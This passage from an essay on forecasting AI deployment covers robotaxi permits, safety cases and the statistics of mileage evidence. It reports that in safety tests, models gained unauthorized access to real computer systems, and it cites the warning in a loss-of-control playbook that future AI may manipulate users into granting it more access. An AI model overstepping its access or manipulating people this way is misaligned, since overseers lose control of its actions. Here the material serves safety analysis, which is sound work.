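| Half | 3.2-fold | 2.4 hours |
| Three quarters | 1.8-fold | 1.4 hours |
| All | none | 45 minutes |

The gap widens quickly. After two years, the first row gives runs of 83 hours and the third gives eight.

Nobody knows how much of the growth came from capability gains rather than permission gains. METR's time horizons, which allow no human help, were doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold a year. That would suggest most of the growth could continue, but only if users extend their runs as fast as the models improve. The longest runs became shorter after mid-January, so users didn't do this immediately. Growth from trust is also limited, because experienced users already let Claude take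 every action without asking in over 40% of sessions, and that share can grow at most 2.5-fold.

### Three forecasts, then one

A better approach is to forecast separately when capability, permission and cost will each allow a launch. For capability, a forecaster can extend the trend in a failure rate measured with a fixed amount of human help. For permission, the forecaster can use legislative calendars and the time earlier applicants waited between permits. For cost, the forecaster can use the number of vehicles per remote worker and the price of the vehicle. The forecast launch date is the latest of the three.

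Suppose the chances of meeting the conditions by the end of 2028 are 70% for capability, 60% for permission and 50% for cost. Multiplying them gives a 21% chance of a launch, but that is correct only if the three are independent. If good software raises the chance of permission to 80%, and having both raises the chance of affordable backup to 75%, the answer is

$$0.70 \times 0.80 \times 0.75 = 42\%.$$

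The three separate forecasts can be the same in both cases. Ignoring the links between them would halve the chance of a launch.

There are good reasons to expect such links. Better software needs fewer helpers, which cuts costs, and serving the public provides data that improves the software. Regulators may also make permission depend on performance. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes this, with five stages from testing with a safety driver to full commercial driverless service. A serious crash can also reveal a software flaw, cause a company to lose its permit and force it to hire more staff. A forecaster can account for this by simulating many futures and including in some of them a crash that delays all three dates.

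### Wording the question

Tesla's 2025 launch in Austin shows how much a forecast can depend on definitions. Good Judgment Open's *In how many US metropolitan areas will Tesla operate* (2025) asked about a commercial service using "Tesla autonomous vehicles" at the end of the year. Under its rules, the presence of a safety driver was "immaterial". The answer was "2 or 3" areas, although Tesla had not yet offered the public a ride without a monitor or driver. The question is clearly worded and measures Tesla's commercial reach well, but someone who saw only the title and the answer would credit Tesla with autonomy it had not shown.

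Even on this generous definition, Tesla fell far short of Elon Musk's forecast. In July 2025 he predicted that Tesla would offer autonomous ride-hailing to about half the US population by the end of the year, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026).

Other questions about the same launch went the other way. Traders on the betting site Polymarket put more than $7 million on whether Tesla would launch a driverless service before July, and Musk called the low odds a "money-making opportunity", as Electrek reported. Tesla began service on June 22, but Hetzner (2025) reported in *Tesla's robotaxi service launched last week* that those who had bet on a launch were heading for a loss because the rules excluded invitation-only services. Manifold's *Will Robotaxis roll out in Austin as planned?* required Level 4 and no safety driver, and resolved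 to "no".

Manifold's *Will we conclude Tesla launched level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025?* (2025) shows how hard it is to fix a forecasting question after it has been written. Its author had ruled out a backup driver behind the wheel but had not anticipated monitors in the passenger seat. Under the revised rules, the answer depended on whether a monitor had to watch the road with a finger on an emergency brake. The rules also excluded remote driving, but Tesla did not publish enough to show how often either kind of human control was available.

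A more robust question might read: "During December 2027, will Tesla complete at least 10,000 paid rides, open to any member of the public, in each of five US metropolitan areas, with no employee in the car or following it, and with remote staff driving less than one mile in 10,000?" The ride minimum rules out a demonstration with one car. The rule against employees following the car closes a loophole that Tesla has used. The question avoids the term "Level 4" because manufacturers assign that label themselves.

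The question still needs a rule for missing data, since Tesla may not publish its remote-driving miles. If missing data counted as "no", the question would partly be about whether Tesla will publish the figure. It may be better to ask two questions, one about rides with no staff aboard, which outsiders can check, and one about remote driving, which is void if no figure appears. The wording of dates also matters. "Will Waymo offer public freeway rides by June 30, 2026?" would have resolved to "yes", but "Will Waymo be offering them on June 30, 2026?" would have resolved to "no", because Waymo had offered the rides earlier but was not offering them that day.

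### When greater capability reduces deployment

Capability and deployment can even move in opposite directions. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, models a firm that chooses how widely to deploy AI, $\alpha$, and how much to spend on security, $d$. Its profit is

$$\pi = (\theta + \mu)\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2} - \frac{\alpha}{\alpha + d}\,\lambda\alpha\theta - d.$$

Here $\theta$ is the AI's capability, $\mu$ is how ready the organization is to use it, and $\lambda$ is how damaging a security breach would be. The first term is the value of the AI's work, and the second is the growing cost of reorganizing around it. The third is the probability of a breach, $\alpha/(\alpha+d)$, times the damage, $\lambda\alpha\theta$.

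When $\lambda\theta$ is above 1, it pays to spend on security. After choosing the best $d$, the firm deploys

$$\alpha^* = \theta + \mu + 1 - 2\sqrt{\lambda\theta}.$$

If $\lambda$ is above 1, this falls as capability rises until $\theta$ reaches $\lambda$, then rises. The table gives values for $\mu = 4$.

| Capability $\theta$ | Costly breaches ($\lambda = 4$) | Cheaper breaches ($\lambda = 1$) | Costly breaches, but access stays fixed |
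|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 9 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| 16 | 5 | 13 | 17 |

In the first case, an AI four times as capable is deployed half as much. An outsider who counted deployments would conclude that the technology had gotten worse.

The result depends on the assumption that firms give more capable AI more access to data and more power to act because their controls have not kept up. In the last column, access stays at its initial level and the paradox disappears. Choi presents the link between capability and access as a condition that holds in some firms, not a general law. He cites a survey in which 74% of organizations gave AI agents more privileges than necessary, but acknowledges that such surveys do not show that access rises with capability. The model also leaves out the possibility that more capable AI is harder to hijack, which would weaken the effect.

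The model is a reason for forecasters not to assume that capability and permission always rise together. It is also a reason to watch for better access controls, which could allow much more deployment without any improvement in the AI.

### Why the cause matters for the economy

Some would object that the economic effects of AI depend on deployment, whatever caused it. A taxi driver who loses fares to robotaxis, for example, loses the same income whether better software or a new permit put them on the road. Patel comes close to this view, calling the speed of AI's deployment and its early value potentially the most important question in the world. A reader who disagreed with Brooks in 2019 argued similarly that even a robotaxi service confined to part of a city would meaningfully affect residents' lives.

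The objection is largely right about this year's effects, which a forecaster should measure by counting rides, prescriptions and finished tasks. Next year's effects depend on whether the cause can continue. The cause can also matter this year. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis replace 1,000 drivers and provide the same number of rides. If 25 remote helpers can support all the cars, each worker now provides 40 times as many rides. If each car needs its own remote driver abroad, rides per worker stay the same and the company has only found cheaper labor.

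## What this means for safety cases

A safety assessor who mistakes a permission gain for a capability gain may approve the removal of the people who were preventing failures. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), it covers the system's whole life, from early development to retirement. A change in permission should therefore lead to a change in the case, even if the software stays the same.

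### The parts of a safety case

UL 4600 is a standard for self-driving vehicles from the American standards body UL. Its third edition, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), sets requirements for a developer's safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) has a similar structure for AI models. It covers topics including sabotage by a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues goals its developer did not intend.

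| Part | Self-driving vehicle | Anthropic's report |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The vehicle and everything that supports it are acceptably safe | The risk of catastrophic harm from a misaligned model is very low |
| Argument | Breaks the claim into smaller ones, such as "the car detects road closures" | Past models and training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals, and tests found none |
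| Evidence | Road tests, simulations, fleet data | Alignment tests before release, experience with earlier models |
| Operating conditions | Permitted roads, speeds and weather | Which models people use, for what, and with which safeguards |
| Acceptance threshold | Chosen by the developer | A verbal rating of the remaining risk |

UL 4600 does not set an acceptable level of risk, as UL (2020) explained when it published the first edition. A bill in Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would set one for self-driving trucks. According to ULSE, which now maintains the standard, the bill would require manufacturers to show that a truck is at least as safe as one without the automation.

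Outsiders may never see a vehicle's safety case. UL 4600 requires an independent assessor, but the assessor can work for the developer, and the developer can keep the safety case's contents private, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, an unofficial guide by a contributor to the standard. Anthropic published its report and let METR review part of it. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the section did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

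### Evidence that includes the helpers

The most common error is to use evidence gathered with human backup to support a claim about the system alone. If a robotaxi drives a million miles with a monitor aboard and doesn't crash, the record supports a claim about the car and its monitor together. Once the operator removes the monitor, the car may still be safe, but the record doesn't show that it is.

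UL 4600 partly guards against this error. It assumes the vehicle drives without human supervision, and its definition of the system under assessment (the "item") includes any service or support that materially affects safety. Remote assistance would presumably count. If so, an operator that halves its remote staff has changed the item and needs to check its safety case, as it would after a software update.

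Safety engineers call anything that could undo a claim a defeater. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists defeaters in a worked safety case for a coding agent. That case supports only the claim that someone could show the agent to be safe once the company has built and tested certain controls. A safety case for a driverless service could likewise list "the operator removes the monitor" as a defeater from the start.

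Evidence from supervised driving still has some value if the developer estimates what the car would have done without each intervention. Helpers can also cause failures, as in the Austin school bus case, so a good safety record without helpers doesn't guarantee that the car will be as safe with them.

### Unable to cause harm, or prevented from causing it

Safety cases for AI models often rest on one of two arguments. One is that the model couldn't cause a certain harm even if it or its user tried (an inability argument). The other is that the model could help cause the harm, but filters, monitoring or restricted access will prevent it (a safeguards argument). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction between capability-based and constraint-based claims.

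Anthropic used both arguments about chemical and biological weapons when it released Claude Opus 5. It treated the model as able to help make known kinds of these weapons, so safety there depends on safeguards. It made an inability argument for the next, more dangerous capability on its scale, which it judged that the model lacked.

A new tool or a more skilled user can defeat an inability argument without any change to the model. Suppose a harmful project has five steps, and a model succeeds at four of them 90% of the time but at the fifth only 1% of the time. Its chance of finishing is about 0.7%. If it gets a tool that completes the fifth step 90% of the time, the chance rises to 59%.

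A safeguards argument can fail because more people gain access. Suppose a filter stops 99% of harmful requests. If a few vetted customers send ten such requests a year, one gets through every ten years. If the public sends 10,000, a hundred get through every year. When Anthropic made Claude Fable 5 generally available, it similarly acknowledged that this opened new pathways to harm. In Anthropic's early data, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, Fable 5 performed about as well as the more restricted Mythos 5 in over 95% of sessions. In the rest, a weaker model takes over. Fable 5's release therefore depended heavily on the safeguards.

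Safeguards may also be missing on a route that nobody considered. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes one such gap, which Anthropic disclosed in its August risk report. For eleven months, the company's filters against biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access. Anthropic searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse, but it retroactively raised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low". The models had not changed since February, but Anthropic had learned that one of the operating conditions in its argument was false.

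Containment can fail in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests in which the company deliberately ran models without their cybersecurity safeguards. A misconfiguration in an outside company's test environment let the models reach the internet, and in three incidents they gained unauthorized access to real computer systems.

### Limiting what a system can reach

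*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, argues that policymakers should act on these outside conditions now. Researchers don't yet understand well how a model's capabilities and tendencies could lead to a loss of human control, but people can already choose where a system works, what it can access and what it may do without approval.

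The playbook divides these choices into deployment context, affordances and permissions. Affordances are the resources and opportunities through which a system can affect the world. For an office assistant, an email account is an affordance, and being allowed to send messages without approval is a permission. The main steps are:

1. Decide whether the setting is high-stakes, as power grids, military systems and AI research are, and whether a failure could spread to other systems.
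2. Ask whether the task needs each affordance, and list everything the system could do with it.
3. Grant the fewest permissions that the task requires, and weigh the benefits of less oversight against the risks.
4. Plan for the possibility that a future system will manipulate users into giving it more access.

This is good advice for a safety case because an assessor can check an access setting much more easily than a model's intentions. But assessors still need to measure capability, because a system that can write convincing fraud could do more with an email account than one that can't. The limits also have to work, and the missing filters and the misconfigured test show that a company can be wrong about its own settings. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic pressure to give AI systems wider access, which may make limits harder to keep than they are today.

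### 275 million miles

Even when cars drive without human backup, road miles are a slow way to show that deaths are rare. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) used this rate to calculate that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its own rate is no higher (by the rule of three). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. A fleet that had a fatal crash would have to drive further.

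| What the fleet must show, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than human drivers', with no failures | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own rate to within 20%, if that rate is similar to human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% lower than human drivers', with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

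The calculation assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes, as the safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini pointed out in a message quoted in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025). But robotaxi software changes often. Waymo's fleet was driving about 4 million miles a week early in 2026, so it would need 69 weeks to drive 275 million. If the company replaced its software every six weeks, which is a guess, each release would cover 24 million miles. Zero deaths over that distance would show only that the release's fatality rate was at most 12.5 per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

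If only a release's own miles count, no release could drive enough of them to show that its rate of fatal crashes is acceptable before the next one replaced it. To use miles from earlier releases, the developer needs a separate argument that the update has not made fatal crashes more likely. That argument is easy to make for a change to the passenger app, but much harder for a change like Waymo's in June, which altered how its cars rank construction zones against other hazards. Changes in injury rates are easier to detect. A fleet of Waymo's size could drive 3.9 million miles in a week, so the developer could quickly detect an update that made injuries much more common.

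UL 4600 requires safety performance indicators, which are measurements that respond sooner than a count of deaths. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* that each indicator attaches a measured threshold to a claim. If the fleet's data cross the threshold, the claim is false, though it can also be false when they don't. Cars entering closed lanes would make a good early indicator, because Waymo recorded thirteen incursions last spring before anyone was hurt. When the data cross a threshold, the operator can reduce speeds, close off an area or ground the fleet.

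The standard also requires developers to record which configuration produced each measurement and to consider whether the indicators need changing after a software update. If the records include staffing and permissions as well as software versions, an assessor can see which evidence still applies.

### From approving everything to checking a sample

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to maintain its servers, and an engineer must approve each change before it takes effect. The claim in the safety case is that at most 1 change in 1,000 does harm, by causing an outage or opening a security hole. The agent has proposed 10,000 changes. Engineers rejected 200 of them, and 3 of the 9,800 they approved did harm. The 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 0.08%, so the claim holds.

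The hospital now wants to let the agent act alone, with engineers reviewing 5% of changes afterwards. The model and its tools stay the same.

| Claim | After the switch | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can reach only certain servers | Survives | A check that access settings are the same |
| The agent's proposals are as good as before | Survives for the same kinds of job | A record of whether staff now give it harder jobs |
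| At most 1 change in 1,000 does harm | Lapses | A test of the 200 rejected changes, then a trial without approval |
| An engineer stops harmful changes before they take effect | False | Tests of automatic checks, if these replace the engineer |
| Engineers can undo a harmful change within an hour | Uncertain, because they have rarely had to | Drills, including at night |
| Reviewers recognize a harmful change | Partly survives | Known bad changes hidden in the sample |
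| The hospital will notice if the agent gets worse | New claim | A calculation of how long detection would take |

The 200 rejected changes matter most. If none of them would have done harm, the agent's harm rate without approval would have been 3 in 10,000, well within the limit. If 50 of them would have, the rate would have been 53 in 10,000, more than five times the limit. The hospital can find out how many were harmful by running them on a copy of its servers before it removes the people who approve changes.

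The log is not enough evidence on its own, because an agent working alone may build further changes on top of a bad one. The hospital would still need a trial. By the rule of three, the trial would need about 3,000 changes made without approval, none of them causing harm, to support the claim. If the hospital ran the trial only on servers that are easy to restore, the result would apply only to those servers.

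As with Utah's sampled renewals, reviewers would find errors slowly. If the agent makes 1,000 changes a month and 0.5% of them do harm, reviewers who check 50 of them would find a harmful change about once every four months. Staff would notice an outage long before that, but a security hole could stay open until an attacker found it.

### Recording a higher tolerance

The hospital might find that 3 changes in 1,000 do harm and decide to go ahead anyway, because faster security updates protect patients' records. That could be sensible. But the safety case should record that the threshold rose from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, who raised it and why, and that the system would have failed under the old one.

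If a safety case doesn't disclose a change in risk tolerance, someone who reads two successive verdicts of "acceptably safe" will assume that both used the same standard, and may conclude that the agent improved when it didn't. Small relaxations also compound. If a company raises its tolerance by a quarter five times, the final tolerance is about three times the original, though no single step looked important.

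Anthropic's August report contains both a changed risk estimate and a changed threshold. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", which it attributed to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. It also rewrote its threshold for novel weapons, which used to cover AI that can "significantly help" people who want to make them and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that, by the company's own account, its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new threshold. Because Anthropic disclosed this, readers can see that the verdict might have been different under the old wording. Outsiders often have to work out such changes by comparing successive versions of a safety framework.

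### The cost of waiting

A higher tolerance can save lives. In a 2017 report, *The Enemy of Good*, David Groves and Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote the mileage study, compared policies that would allow self-driving cars once they were 10%, 75% or 90% better than human drivers (Canadian Underwriter, *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*). They found that allowing the cars when they are merely better than human drivers, rather than waiting until they are nearly perfect, could save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years (RAND, *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*). In the long term, the 10% policy saved more lives than the stricter ones under every combination of conditions they explored.

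Suppose human drivers would kill 100 people a year on trips that self-driving cars could take over, and that in ten years the cars will be 90% safer than human drivers. Waiting until then would mean 1,000 deaths, while switching now to cars that are 10% safer would mean 900. If experience on public roads also brings the better software two years sooner, the ten-year total falls to 740.

The argument is strong, but it depends on knowing that the cars are already 10% better. Demonstrating a 10% lower death rate by Kalra and Paddock's method would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or about 245 years at Waymo's early 2026 pace. A regulator who follows the 10% policy must therefore rely partly on simulations, injury rates and judgment. If the judgment is wrong, the early cars may kill more people than they save. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) also warns that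 public backlash after a crash could stop the industry and delay the benefits.

The case for accepting risk is also stronger when the AI replaces something harmful. Robotaxis replace human drivers, who sometimes kill people, and automated prescription renewals may prevent missed doses. Waiting to release a frontier model has downsides too, but they are harder to compare with a small chance of catastrophe.

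### San Francisco's staged permits

A regulator can allow a service before anyone has proved it safe and still limit the harm if it turns out to be unsafe. In September 2025 SFCTA, the city's transportation authority, proposed a way to do this for robotaxis. State agencies would have to adopt it, because the city has little control over the permits. Each stage has its own limits:

| Stage | Miles needed to enter | Cars per 250,000 residents | Top speed | Where and when |
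|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | None | 100 | 65 mph | Almost anywhere, at any time |
| Driverless pilot, no fares | 2 million with a safety driver | 50 | 25 mph | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings |
| Commercial 1 | 1 million driverless | 100 | 25 mph | Mainly quiet residential areas, evenings |
| Commercial 2 | 2 million driverless | 500 | 35 mph | Outside the urban core, midday and evenings |
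| Commercial 3 | 5 million driverless | 1,000 | 65 mph | Almost anywhere, including freeways, at any time |

To advance, an operator must also stay below limits on crashes, injuries, deaths, blocked emergency crews and unplanned stops. The limits on crashes, injuries and deaths are national rates for human drivers and are the same at every stage, while the limit on unplanned stops becomes 40 times stricter between the pilot and the last stage. SFCTA calls these numbers placeholders. An operator that exceeds a limit may drop back a stage or lose its permit, and the regulator must explain its decision either way.

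The step from testing to the driverless pilot relies on evidence from supervised driving. The proposal treats a worse record than ordinary motorists' as a red flag, because cars with trained safety drivers should do better. But it would let a fleet advance with up to 500,000 disengagements per 100 million miles, or one every 200 miles. If only one in a thousand of those disengagements would have ended in a property-damage crash without the safety driver, the cars would have 500 such crashes per 100 million miles, almost four times the limit.

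The mileage requirements are also too small to measure crash rates well. SFCTA tested the proposal on simulated data for an invented company, Omicron. After about 309,000 driverless miles, one property-damage crash gave Omicron a rate of 324 crashes per 100 million miles, far above the limit of 132, so it went on provisional status. A fleet exactly at the limit would have at least one crash over that distance about a third of the time. A fleet with twice the permitted crash rate would have about a one-in-four chance of meeting the crash limit after a million miles and moving on to paid service.

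SFCTA accepts this weakness because it designed the stages to manage risk, which it distinguishes from proving safety statistically. A bad fleet that reached paid service by luck would still be small, and would drive at no more than 25 mph, in the evening, mostly on quiet streets. It would need another million driverless miles with an acceptable record before the regulator let it expand.
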